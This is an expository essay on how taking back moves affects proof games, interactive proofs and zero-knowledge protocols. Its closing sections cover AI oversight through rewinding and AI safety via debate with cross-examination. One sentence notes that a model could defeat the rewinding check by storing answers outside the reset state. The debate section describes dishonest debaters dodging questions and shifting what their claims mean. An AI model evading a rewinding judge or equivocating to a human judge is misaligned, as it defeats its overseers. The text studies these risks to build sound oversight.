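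*Introduction to clarithmetic III* uses a similar requirement for a different family of games. A sentence is a theorem of its system CLA9 exactly when Peano arithmetic can prove that a specific machine wins the sentence's game. For the stronger system CLA10, it is enough that Peano arithmetic can prove that a winning machine exists, even if it can't prove that any specific machine wins.

Giving the prover a deadline also makes the result depend on provability. Ken (2024), in *Games with backtracking options corresponding to the ordinal analysis of PA*, starts with an ordering of the numbers in which every non-empty set has a first element. The critic pretends to have a non-empty set without one. The prover asks whether particular numbers are in the set, and whenever the critic says yes to a number, the critic must also name a member that comes before it in the ordering. The prover wins if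 the critic contradicts a previous answer before an ordinal clock runs out.

The critic is bluffing, since no such set exists, but can still win if the ordering is long enough. In the simplest version, the clock starts at ω^h, where h is the height of the proof whose existence the game tests, and the critic has a winning strategy if the ordering is longer than ω^(h+1) + ω. If the critic can win for every h, the corresponding theory cannot prove the claim, even though the claim is true.

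Ken obtains games for stronger theories by letting the prover return to an earlier position and change a move while keeping the critic's answers. The simplest game corresponds to a theory that allows induction only for statements with one block of "there is" in front. Each further level of backtracking corresponds to allowing one more alternation between "there is" and "for every" in those statements. The orderings that the theory can handle also get longer, from those below ω^ω to those below ω^(ω^ω), and so on towards ε₀.

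### Changing one's mind about changing one's mind

In the minimum game, the prover never needs to return to a number after giving it up. If f(1) is less than f(0), for example, then f is not smallest at 0. Logicians use the term 1-backtracking for games in which the prover may go back to an earlier move but can never resume the line of play it abandoned.

In *Interactive Realizers and Monads*, Berardi and de'Liguoro (2010) explain when this is enough. Suppose the prover claims that either some number has property A or no number does, and starts by defending "no number does". If a computation can check whether a number has property A, a critic who names one that does refutes the prover's position for good, and the prover can forget everything that depended on it. If A is more complicated, the apparent counterexample may itself depend on a guess, so the prover might have been wrong to give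 up the original position.

One of Coquand's examples needs this second change of mind. The prover claims that f is either bounded or unbounded.

1. The prover first says that f is unbounded, and the critic names a number N for f to exceed.
2. The prover doesn't look for such a value, but goes back and says that f never exceeds N.
3. The critic has to name an x with f(x) greater than N, or lose.
4. The prover returns to the abandoned claim that f is unbounded and gives x as the answer to the critic's original N.

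With 1-backtracking, the prover could repeat that f is unbounded, but the critic could then choose a new N. Aschieri (2015), in *Game Semantics and the Geometry of Backtracking*, compares the levels of backtracking to courts, where an appeal judge can reverse an ordinary judge's decision but ordinary judges can't reverse each other's. At level 2, a player may reverse a decision to backtrack, and at level 3, they may reverse that reversal.

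These levels of backtracking correspond to how much classical logic a proof uses. A proof that applies "p or not p" only when p is a statement that some number passes a computable test gives the prover a computable winning strategy with 1-backtracking. If p contains up to n alternating quantifiers, the prover may need n levels. Aschieri remarks that many theorems of arithmetic need only the first level, and many theorems of analysis only the second.

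Aschieri and Stefano Berardi describe the first-level strategies as programs that learn, which they call learning-based realizers. The program keeps a finite list of facts that starts empty. Suppose it must defend the claim that either some y passes a test or none does. With an empty list, it guesses that none does. If the critic names an m that passes, the program adds this fact to its list, returns to the choice, and defends "some y passes" by naming m. In a longer game, the program returns to the earliest choice that it would now make differently. Aschieri shows that this strategy always wins eventually, for claims written without negation or "if … then".

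In *Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic* (2011), Aschieri also proves the converse for a larger class of learning programs, so these programs correspond one to one with the computable winning strategies with 1-backtracking. *A sequent calculus for Limit Computable Mathematics* matches the same strategies to infinite proofs in a restricted system with the ω-rule. With unlimited backtracking, every true claim has a computable winning strategy, but with 1-backtracking only some do. A computable winning strategy with 1-backtracking shows that the prover can learn enough to defend the claim without reviving a discarded guess.

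The players' levels of backtracking also affect how long a debate over a lemma can last. Earlier bounds on the length were towers of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), about as high as the lemma's number of layers. Aschieri found a bound whose height depends instead on the levels of backtracking. For a lemma with 1,000 layers, the earlier bound is a tower of height 1,001, but if both players have level 2, a tower of height 3 is enough.

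The player with the lower level determines the bound on the debate's length, which surprised Aschieri, who had expected it to be the player with the higher level. If a player with level 5 debates one with level 1, the length is at most roughly exponential in the size of the strategies. Against a player with level 2, the bound is a double exponential. A player with a simple strategy can therefore limit the length of the debate, however often the opponent changes their mind. Even a single exponential can be far too long in practice, so these results don't guarantee that a real debate will finish.

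### Switching games without taking back moves

Andreas Blass studied games in which the prover of "A or B" plays both games side by side and needs to win only one. The prover can switch between the games but can't take back a move in either. *Toggling operators in computability logic* (Japaridze, 2009) illustrates this with two chessboards. The prover plays white on one and black on the other, copies each of the opponent's moves from one board to the other, and so wins on one of them (if we count a draw as a win for black). The prover needs no skill at chess, and winning this way doesn't show which colour has the advantage. Copying would no longer be enough if the prover had to win either the first board or both of two further boards, because one board would be left unpaired.

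Japaridze also considers provers who must choose between A and B but may change their choice. Suppose the critic names a number x, and the prover must say whether x has some property p. A computable winning strategy shows different things about p depending on how freely the prover may change the answer.

| The prover's choice | What a computable winning strategy shows |
|---|---|
| Final | A program can decide p |
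| Starts at "no", with one switch to "yes" allowed | A program can confirm p whenever it holds |
| Changeable any finite number of times | A program can reach the right answer and keep it |
| Not required | Nothing about p |

The properties in the third row are exactly those that a program could decide with an oracle for the halting problem. In this game, the prover's last choice must be right, and a prover who never stops changing it loses. The critic never knows whether a choice is the last one, and the prover may not know either. In Coquand's game, by contrast, the prover wins as soon as they reach a true atomic statement, so the judge can tell when the game is over.

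## Can an extra power let a false claim win?

Taking back moves doesn't help the prover of a false arithmetical claim as long as the critic can always find the false branch. In 2026 Coquand discussed two games in which the critic can't always find it, one due to Sergei Soloviev and one to Stefano Berardi. In both games, the prover of a false claim has a single strategy that beats every critic the rules allow.

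### A critic whose answers grow too slowly

Soloviev's example is the Ackermann game, in which the prover falsely claims that some A(x) is at least as large as every y, and the critic may use only primitive recursive strategies. Neither player has a winning strategy when the prover's choice of x is final. But a prover who may go back and change x wins by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until the critic answers with a y no larger than A(x).

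One common version of A begins 1, 3, 7, 61, and the next value has far too many digits to write out. Suppose the critic always answers the prover's number x with 10^(x+2). Its first four answers, from 100 to 100,000, are all successful refutations. But when the prover names 4, the critic answers only a million and loses. Every other permitted critic eventually loses too, because A outgrows all primitive recursive functions. Keeping a record of earlier moves doesn't help the critic, because the prover always plays 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the critic's answers still form a primitive recursive sequence.

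Soloviev proves a more general theorem. Suppose a program can list all the permitted critics, and the prover can compute a way to beat each of them from any position. The prover first guesses that it is facing the first critic on the list and plays accordingly. If the critic makes a move that the guessed critic wouldn't make, the prover returns to the start and guesses the next one on the list. It wins once it guesses the right critic, if not before. If the prover couldn't go back, it might have to know in advance which critic it was facing.

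Coquand concludes that when the players are unequal, for example in computing power, the stronger can lead the weaker to believe something false. But the prover needs very little computing power here, only enough to count and to check whether each answer is at most A(x). A primitive recursive program can do this check because it can stop calculating A(x) once the result is bound to exceed the answer. So the prover could win this way even if both players had the same computing limits, as long as only the prover may go back.

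Soloviev lets the prover go back even after losing. If the critic had that power instead, it could win against any x the prover named by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it passed A(x).

### A false claim about functions

In Berardi's example, a player may choose a whole function from natural numbers to natural numbers in one move. The prover claims that there is a function f such that for every x there is a y with f(x) = 0 and f(y) ≠ 0.

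This is false. If f had this property, f(x) would be 0 for every x, but the property also requires a y at which f is not 0.

The prover can nevertheless beat any critic whose answer depends only on finitely many values of the function just offered:

1. The prover offers f₀, which is 1 everywhere, and the critic names some x.
2. The prover goes back and offers f₁, which is 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else. If the critic names 0, the prover answers y = 1 and wins, because f₁(0) = 0 and f₁(1) = 1.
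3. If the critic names any other number, the prover goes back and offers f₂, which is 0 at 0 and 1, and 1 everywhere else. If the critic names 0 or 1, the prover wins with y = 2.
4. The prover continues in this way. Each fₙ is 0 below n and 1 from n onwards, so the prover wins with y = n as soon as the critic names a number below n.

The critic's answer to the function that is 0 everywhere shows why it must eventually do this. Suppose it would look at the values up to 200 and then name 50. The functions f₂₀₁, f₂₀₂ and so on have the same values up to 200, so the critic would name 50 for them too, and lose. Logicians call such a critic continuous, because its answer stays the same if the function changes only at large enough inputs.

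An unrestricted critic wins easily by naming an x at which f is not 0, or any number if f is 0 everywhere. But the critic must know whether f is 0 everywhere, and checking finitely many values can't confirm that it is.

The restriction also excludes some simple critics. One such critic searches for the first x at which f is not 0. It would answer n to each fₙ after looking up finitely many values, and would never lose to this strategy. The rules exclude it because its search would never end on the function that is 0 everywhere. They also exclude a critic who ignores the functions and names 0, 1, 2 and so on in successive rounds, because its answers depend on how many rounds have passed. The soundness of this game therefore depends on whether we allow such critics.

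### The same argument for countable choice

Continuity already had a legitimate use before Berardi found this example. Under the axiom of countable choice, if for every number x there is a y such that P(x, y), then there is a function f such that P(x, f(x)) for every x. Berardi, Bezem and Coquand describe a game for this axiom in *On the Computational Content of the Axiom of Choice* (1998). The prover claims that either such a function exists or some x has no suitable y, and can switch between these two claims.

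The prover starts with the function that is 0 everywhere. The critic objects that P(x, 0) is false for some x. The prover switches sides and claims that this x has no suitable y, so the critic has to supply one. The prover then goes back, changes the function's value at x to the critic's y, and offers the new function. If the critic objects at the same x again, it has to deny a statement it already asserted. The prover can then win by copying the critic's moves from one side of the dispute to the other.

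For example, let P(x, y) mean that y is greater than x, and suppose the critic always objects at x = f(0). At first f(0) = 0, so the critic objects at 0. When the prover asks for a suitable y, the critic says 5. The prover changes f(0) to 5, so the critic now objects at 5, where f is still 0. When the prover asks again, the critic says 9. The prover changes f(5) to 9, but f(0) is still 5, so the critic objects at 5 again and has to deny that 9 is greater than 5.

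A continuous critic must eventually repeat itself like this. If it never did, the prover's functions would approach a limit function. The critic's answer to that limit would depend on only finitely many of its values. From some point on, the prover's functions would all share those values, so the critic would give them all the same answer.

As Berardi and colleagues point out, a critic who names 0, 1, 2 and so on can make the game go on forever. No strategy that works without knowing P can beat every critic. Such a strategy would use only countably many functions, f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, and let P(x, y) mean that y = g(x). The critic can object to each fₙ at n, and answer g(x) whenever the prover asks for a suitable y for x. Everything the critic says is true, so the prover can't catch it in a contradiction. Restricting the game to continuous critics can let the prover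 win a false claim, but allowing all critics can stop the prover from winning a true one.

Berardi and colleagues turned the prover's strategy for choice into a program as part of a realizability interpretation, which assigns to every theorem a program that serves as evidence for it. If classical arithmetic with countable choice proves that some number passes a computable test, the interpretation gives a program that finds such a number. *On the Computational Content of the Axiom of Choice* (Berardi, 2022), a talk about this work, uses the example of Higman's lemma. The lemma implies that in any infinite sequence of words over a finite alphabet, deleting letters from some word gives an earlier word in the sequence. The original proof uses choice, and the aim is to find two such words by following the proof instead of trying every pair. Berardi and colleagues found in experiments that their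 programs were inefficient, apparently because they discard too much from earlier attempts.

No sound interpretation can do the same for Berardi's false formula, because arithmetic refutes it. Coquand concludes that we can't determine from continuity arguments alone which formulas have a realizability interpretation.

The two games differ in the limit of the prover's functions. In the choice game, the limit has an approved value at every number the critic has asked about, so a continuous critic has no good objection to it. The soundness proof by Berardi and colleagues uses such a limit. In the other game, the limit is 0 everywhere. The prover answers fₙ with y = n, which grows each time, and no y wins for the limit. Continuity shows only that the critic must treat some late function like the limit, so we still have to show that the limit itself is a good answer.

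*A Computational Interpretation of the Axiom of Determinacy in Arithmetic* (Hida, 2012) uses continuity to interpret the axiom of determinacy, which says that in every game where two players take turns naming numbers forever, one player has a winning strategy. In set theory, this axiom contradicts the full axiom of choice. Hida's interpretation also supports the statement that every set of infinite sequences is open, meaning that a finite part of any sequence in the set is enough to show that the sequence belongs there. This is false in ordinary mathematics, because the set containing only 0, 0, 0, … is not open. Hida's system avoids a contradiction because it doesn't guarantee that this set exists.

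### Letting the critic go back too

Suppose the critic in Berardi's game may also take back moves. It first answers any function f with x = 0. If f(0) is not 0, the prover has no good reply. Otherwise the prover has to name a y at which f is not 0. The critic then takes back its first move and names that y as its x, and the prover has no good reply because it now needs f(y) to be 0. The critic has looked at only two values of f, so taking back one move makes up for not being able to inspect the whole function.

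This is also a winning strategy for the negation of Berardi's formula. If we play the two strategies against each other, we get the following debate:

| Move | Player | What the player does | Move it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prover | Offers f₀ | Start |
| 2 | Critic | Names x = 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Prover | Goes back and offers f₁ | Start |
| 4 | Critic | Names x = 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Prover | Answers y = 1 | 4 |
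| 6 | Critic | Goes back and names x = 1 | 3 |
| 7 | Prover | Goes back and offers f₂ | Start |
| 8 | Critic | Names x = 0 | 7 |
| 9 | Prover | Answers y = 2 | 8 |
| 10 | Critic | Goes back and names x = 2 | 7 |
| 11 | Prover | Goes back and offers f₃ | Start |

The last four moves of each cycle repeat with larger numbers, and the debate never ends. Debates between winning strategies over an arithmetical lemma always end, but they may never end once players can choose whole functions.

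### Blame for an endless debate

Coquand states a theorem, based on Berardi's first remark, that lets us blame exactly one player for an infinite debate. We count the start as move 0 and divide the debate into consecutive segments. The start can form a segment by itself, and the last move of every other segment must answer its first. By the theorem, every infinite debate has exactly one such division, and the same player makes the last move of every segment after the start. The other player, who leaves all these moves unanswered, is to blame.

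In this debate the segments are [0,0], [1,2], [3,6], [7,10] and so on. Moves 2, 6 and 10 answer moves 1, 3 and 7, as required. Move 4 also answers move 3, but we can't end the third segment there, because the next segment would begin with move 5, which nobody answers. If we began with [0,3] instead, the next segment would be [4,5], and the one after that would begin with move 6, which nobody answers either.

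The critic makes moves 2, 6 and 10, so the blame falls on the prover, who is defending the false formula. The prover never answers the objections x = 0 to f₀, x = 1 to f₁ and x = 2 to f₂. No answer would work, because f₀(0), f₁(1) and f₂(2) all equal 1.

An earlier paper by Coquand, in *Interaction Sequences*, had shown that every infinite debate contains an endless chain of such segments. Berardi noticed that the division is unique, so we can't blame both players. Coquand also uses the division to continue a debate past infinity, with the blamed player moving next. This wouldn't save the prover here, since all the old objections are correct and the critic can refute any new function the same way.

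The theorem doesn't help a judge who has to stop the debate after finitely many moves. We can divide a finite debate into segments too, but the last segment always ends with the latest move, so the player whose turn it is always gets the blame. After move 10 the segments are the four above, and the prover is blamed. After move 9 they are [0,7] and [8,9], and the critic is blamed. The judge could resolve this by making the prover answer the objection to f₂ before offering f₃, but this would take away the prover's right to go back.

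## What does rewinding do in an interactive proof?

In an interactive proof, a judge tests the prover's claim by asking random questions. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the judge must finish in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the claim's length. Because the questions are random, completeness and soundness allow for a small chance of error.

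Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, describe a protocol for checking a sum that is too long to add up. As a small example, let h(x, y) = x + y + xy, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of h with x and y each 0 or 1 add up to 10, when they actually add up to 5.

1. The judge asks for h(x, 0) + h(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 3x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 5. The prover has to send a different line, such as 2x + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 6.
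2. The judge picks a random x between 1 and 1,000, say 7. The prover's line gives 18, so the prover must now defend the claim that h(7, 0) + h(7, 1) = 18. The true value is 22.
3. The judge asks for h(7, y) as a formula in y. The prover sends 8y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18. The true formula is 8y + 7.
4. The judge picks a random y, say 2, and calculates h(7, 2) = 23. The prover's formula gives 21, so the judge rejects the claim.

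Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a lying prover has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection in each round. For example, the line 2x + 4 would have fooled the judge if the judge had picked x = 3. With 100 variables instead of two, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the protocol has only 100 rounds.

Adi Shamir extended this method to every claim in PSPACE, the class of claims that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. These are also the claims that a prover and a critic can settle in a game with polynomially many moves. A judge who asks random questions can therefore take the place of a critic who has unlimited computing power.

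### Extracting a secret

*Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) presented a signature scheme that requires little computation from the card. The scheme is based on a protocol in which the prover shows that it knows a secret number w.

In a small example, both players know the numbers g = 2 and h = 13, and they keep only remainders after dividing by 23. The secret is w = 7, because 2^7 = 128 leaves remainder 13. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so the players keep only remainders after dividing by 11 when they work with exponents.

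1. The prover picks a random r, say 5, and sends a = 2^5, which leaves remainder 9.
2. The judge sends a random challenge e between 0 and 7, say 3.
3. The prover answers z = r + ew = 5 + 3·7 = 26, which leaves remainder 4.
4. The judge checks that g^z equals a·h^e. Both leave remainder 16, so the judge accepts.

Now suppose we return the prover to the moment after it sent a, and send the challenge 5 instead. It answers 5 + 5·7 = 40, which leaves remainder 7. Subtracting the first answer from the second cancels r and leaves 7 − 4 = (5 − 3)·w, or 3 = 2w. The solution is w = 7, because 14 leaves remainder 3 after division by 11.

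So anyone who can answer two challenges after the same first message can calculate w. A prover who can't calculate w can prepare for only one challenge. To prepare for the challenge 3, for example, it can choose z = 1 and work backwards to a = 4. This passes the check, since 2^1 and 4·13³ both leave remainder 2, but the judge sends 3 only one time in eight. With challenges of t bits, the chance of guessing correctly is 2^−t.

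*On Σ-protocols* (Damgård, 2010) turns this into a general method for extracting the secret from any prover who wins more often than that. The prover's possible runs form a table with a row for each set of random choices it might make, a column for each challenge, and a mark wherever it would win. The extractor tries entries at random until it finds a mark, then rewinds the prover and tries other challenges in the same row. The row may have no second mark, so after a while the extractor gives up and starts again. This doesn't happen too often, because more than half of all marks are in rows where the prover wins at least half its average rate. If the prover wins with probability ε, the number of attempts the extractor needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

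A win in Schnorr's protocol shows that the prover knows w, which Damgård takes to mean that one could use the prover to compute w efficiently. The judge can already confirm that w exists by checking that h is a power of g. Rewinding the prover happens only in the proof that the protocol works, not in an ordinary run.

### Faking a conversation

A protocol is zero-knowledge if the judge learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Cryptographers prove this by constructing a simulator, a program that produces realistic conversations without knowing the secret. If the judge could have produced such conversations alone, it can't have learned anything from a real one.

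For an honest judge, the simulator can choose e and z first and calculate a from them, like the cheating prover above. But a dishonest judge might choose e after looking at a, so the simulator guesses e, sends the value of a calculated from that guess, and rewinds the judge to try again if the guess was wrong. With eight possible challenges, this takes eight attempts on average.

With 2^128 possible challenges, the simulator would take far too long to finish. Damgård points out that nobody knows whether a dishonest judge could then learn w over many conversations. Rotem proves in *Goldreich-Krawczyk Revisited* that no efficient simulator can work by running the judge's program without looking inside it, unless w can be calculated efficiently from h. Long challenges therefore rule out the usual proof that the protocol is zero-knowledge, but short ones make cheating easy. Repeating the protocol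 with short challenges, one run after another, avoids both problems.

### When the judge can reset the prover

The extractor's method becomes an attack if the judge can really reset the prover. *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000) points out that cutting the power to an ordinary smart card resets it. If the card then reuses the same random value r, a judge who sends two different challenges learns the secret w.

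Other zero-knowledge protocols also leak information when the judge can rewind the prover. In one, the prover shows that it can colour the points of a network with three colours so that connected points always differ. The prover shuffles the colours at random and locks each point's colour in a separate box. The judge then picks two connected points, and the prover opens their boxes. Normally the prover reshuffles the colours before each round, so the judge learns only that the two colours differ. If the judge can reset the prover to the same shuffle, it can pick a new pair each time until it knows the whole colouring.

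*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) describes how to prevent this. The judge must commit to its questions in its first message. The prover then computes its random choices from that message using a pseudorandom function with a secret key, whose values look random to anyone without the key. To ask a different question, the judge has to send a different first message, so the prover uses a different shuffle. Canetti and colleagues used this idea to construct resettable zero-knowledge proofs for all claims in NP, the claims with short proofs that are easy to check. They assumed that recovering an exponent such as w is hard when the numbers are large.

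They also pointed out that this can't work for proofs of knowledge as cryptographers usually define them. The usual definition requires an extractor that gets the secret just by running and rewinding the prover, and a judge who can reset the prover could get it the same way. Barak and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the extractor read the prover's program, which a judge with someone else's smart card can't do.

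### When the prover can reset the judge

Suppose instead that the prover can restart the judge with the same random choices. In the sum protocol, the prover could play one losing run to find out the judge's first number. If that number is 3, the prover restarts the judge and sends 2x + 4, which has the correct value at 3. The prover can then answer every later question truthfully and still win with a false claim.

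Barak and colleagues also protect the judge with a pseudorandom function, which the judge uses to calculate each challenge from everything the players have said so far. The prover gets the same challenge if it repeats its messages and an unpredictable new one if it changes them. So it can no longer prepare for a challenge it has already seen, but it can keep changing its first message until it gets a lucky one.

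If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−k, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 2^−k)^N. This is close to N/2^k when N is much smaller than 2^k.

| Attempts | Chance of cheating if k = 20 | Chance of cheating if k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 5,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 220,000 |

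Many short rounds give much less protection than one long round against a prover who can rewind. Suppose a protocol has 40 rounds, and a cheating prover has an even chance of getting a lucky challenge in each round and must be lucky every time. Without rewinding, it succeeds with probability 2^−40. If it can return to the start of the current round, it needs only two attempts per round on average, or 80 in total. With a single 40-bit challenge, the probability without rewinding is the same, but a prover who can rewind needs about a trillion attempts on average.

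Under Barak and colleagues' bound, a prover who sends m messages across all its attempts at a c-round protocol can increase its chance of cheating successfully by a factor of at most m^c.

The same problem arises in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, where the prover calculates the challenges itself by applying a public hash function to its messages. This lets it write down the whole proof without a conversation, but it can also privately try as many messages as it has time for. Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026), in *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs*, show that for a large class of protocols, evaluating the hash function Q times increases a prover's chance of cheating successfully by a factor of at most Q + 1, however many rounds there are. The chance being multiplied is typically that of a lucky guess in at least one round, so it already covers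 provers who need to be lucky only once.

No such repair works for every claim if the prover has unlimited computing power. The judge has a limited supply of random choices, and each run can reveal more of them. Barak and colleagues show that the prover can eventually almost predict what the judge will do next. The judge is then hardly better off than one who uses no randomness. So only claims in a slightly extended version of NP have proofs that remain sound against such a prover.

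If a simulator works for every judge without looking inside the judge's program, a prover who can reset the judge can run that simulator against the real judge and win without knowing the secret. A protocol with such a simulator can therefore stay sound under resets only if the judge could have decided the claim efficiently without the prover.

### Why taking back moves is harmless in logic

Taking back moves doesn't help the prover in Coquand's game, as long as the critic can always find the false branch. The critic's reply would refute the prover's choice even if the prover had known the reply in advance.

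Rewinding doesn't help a prover fool a sound judge who makes no random choices. No sequence of messages can make that judge accept a false claim, so going back only lets the prover try more sequences that fail. When the judge's questions are random, some sequences do make it accept a false claim, and soundness means only that the prover is unlikely to find one in a single attempt.

For example, in the game where the prover guesses the critic's hidden 0 or 1, a prover whose guess is final wins half the time if the critic chooses at random, but one who can take back a guess always wins.

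Resetting the judge doesn't help the prover if the judge reveals all its random choices before the prover says anything, because the prover already knows those choices when it writes its reply. Barak and colleagues mention protocols of this kind, in which the prover replies with a single message.

It also matters who remembers the earlier attempts. Coquand's critic may remember them, but doesn't need to if it can always find a false branch. A judge that has been reset has no record of the earlier attempts, so it can't limit how many the prover gets.

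### A prover who can't adapt its answers

The judge can also use rewinding to make the prover more reliable. If it returns the prover to the same state before each question, the prover's answer to one question can't depend on the other questions. The prover then behaves like a fixed table with one answer for each possible question.

In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser show that such a table can prove exactly the same claims as several provers who can't communicate. They compare these provers to two bank robbery suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Innocent suspects benefit because each can confirm the other's story.

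A table can replace the separate provers if it has an entry for each prover and each series of questions that prover might hear. Two provers can replace a table by the following check, which Babai and colleagues attribute to Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson:

1. The judge asks the first prover all the questions it would have looked up in the table.
2. It picks one of these questions at random and asks the second prover the same question.
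3. It rejects the claim if the two answers differ, or if it would have rejected a table with the first prover's answers.

The second prover hears only one question, so its answers form a fixed table. If the first prover's answers all match this table, the provers can do no better than the table alone. If the first prover changes even one answer to suit the other questions, the judge may catch it. With 100 questions, cheating provers escape detection about 99% of the time, but their chance of escaping in all of 1,000 repetitions is less than 1 in 20,000. This holds even if the provers talk to each other between repetitions.

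This small change makes interactive proofs much more powerful. They cover PSPACE when a single prover can adapt its answers, and NEXP when the answers come from a fixed table or two separate provers. NEXP contains the claims with exponentially long proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than PSPACE.

We can find the best strategy for a prover who can adapt by working backwards from the end of the conversation. This takes only polynomial memory because we can treat each position separately. We can't choose the entries of a table separately, because one entry may matter in many conversations. Fortnow and colleagues therefore guess the whole table, which is exponentially long, and count how many of the judge's possible random choices would make the judge accept. This shows that a table can't prove anything outside NEXP.

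Babai and colleagues proved that a prover can use a table to prove any true statement in NEXP. The prover encodes the exponentially long proof as a table of values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so the prover can't change one part of the proof without changing most of the table. The judge first checks a few random places to test whether the table is close to a low-degree polynomial. The judge then uses the sum protocol to check the proof, and looks up the last value it needs in the table.

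### Rewinding an AI model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) applies rewinding to AI models. A judge who controls the computer running a model can save the model's state and restore it before each question. The aim is to check long computations that rely on an oracle, such as a person's judgment, using only a few of the oracle's answers.

This isn't possible for all computations. Suppose the prover claims that an oracle answers "yes" to all 2^n questions of length n. A single "no" would make the claim false, but a judge who asks only a few questions would probably miss it. Fortnow and colleagues used such claims to show that even several provers can't always convince a judge when there is an oracle. Guan and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations, in which changing a small share of the oracle's answers doesn't change the result.

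The prover first writes down the oracle's answers and the steps of the computation. If the result is wrong but follows from these answers, more than a certain small share of them must be false. If that share is 1%, for example, a judge who checks 300 random answers will find at least one false answer more than 95% of the time.

The prover encodes this record but doesn't send it. To read part of the record, the judge rewinds the prover to the moment when the record was complete and asks for that part, so the prover can't adjust the record to fit the judge's other questions. Existing systems use cryptography to stop the prover from changing its record, which takes more computing time. When Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography in one of the fastest systems with rewinding, the prover ran about twice as fast.

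They also tested the method on computations that used up to 67 million answers from a program that recognises handwritten digits. The judge needed only about 76 of these answers. For the largest computation, checking the result took an eighth as long as repeating it, not counting the judge's one-time preparation.

The method is no longer sound if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset. For example, the model could keep a list of the questions it has already answered and adjust its later answers to match.

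## What does cross-examination add to a debate?

Cross-examination lets a player in a debate question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate. The copy, an AI model, starts from the same saved state before each question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit one another. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this rule in 2019, after experiments in which people arguing for wrong answers kept changing what their words meant.

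### Debate as first proposed

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer by themselves. Two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave more true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

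Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. The first player says Alaska and the second says Bali. The judge thinks Bali sounds warmer, but the first player points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't find another argument that would change the judge's mind. They don't discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because one line of argument is enough if both players choose their best replies. A player who changes their answer halfway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

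The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question, but they also analyse a simplified case in which the judge is a polynomial-time program and the players have unlimited computing power.

Without a debate, such a judge can settle only the questions in P, the ones a program can answer in polynomial time. If one player may make a statement, the judge can also settle questions in NP by checking the evidence in that statement. With two or more statements, the debate works like the semantic game, except that the judge's program replaces the atomic statement.

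If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. This follows from a standard theorem that turns any such question into a series of "there is" and "for every" moves. Like interactive proofs with a single prover who can adapt its answers, these debates can't decide questions outside PSPACE.

For example, suppose the prover claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100. It states the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, so the critic names that half and the prover splits it again. After 100 rounds one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge settles a question about more than 10^30 numbers with about 100 additions and one primality test. But the players need to know the exact counts, which is why the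 model assumes they have unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two players argued about which digit an image showed. They could argue only by revealing pixels to the judge, a program that saw very few of them. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The players could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them, whereas people who argue in words can lie.

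### Debaters who changed what they meant

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One debater argued for the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

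At first the debaters could write more or less whatever they liked, and even very smart judges who spent about an hour on each debate were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team then made the debates recursive. In each round, both debaters write a short argument of two to four claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. The debaters write at the same time, because a debater who could choose how to break the problem down had an advantage. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

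These rules made it harder to dodge a question, but a debater could still change what a claim meant. Suppose the prover claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. They say there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the critic disputes the first part, the prover lists 2, 3 and 5. If the critic disputes the second, the prover lists 5 and 7. Each reply sounds fine alone, but the prover has counted 5 twice.

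Here the critic could ask what "between" means. The physics debates had more ambiguous phrases than anyone could clear up in the 250 characters allowed for an argument. One debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, but the tub overflows only if the ice and air together displace more. The judge couldn't just penalise vagueness, since honest debaters had to be vague too.

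### Questioning a copy

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing a particular claim, so the copy has seen nothing that came later. Each question and each answer can be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't have to follow the rest.

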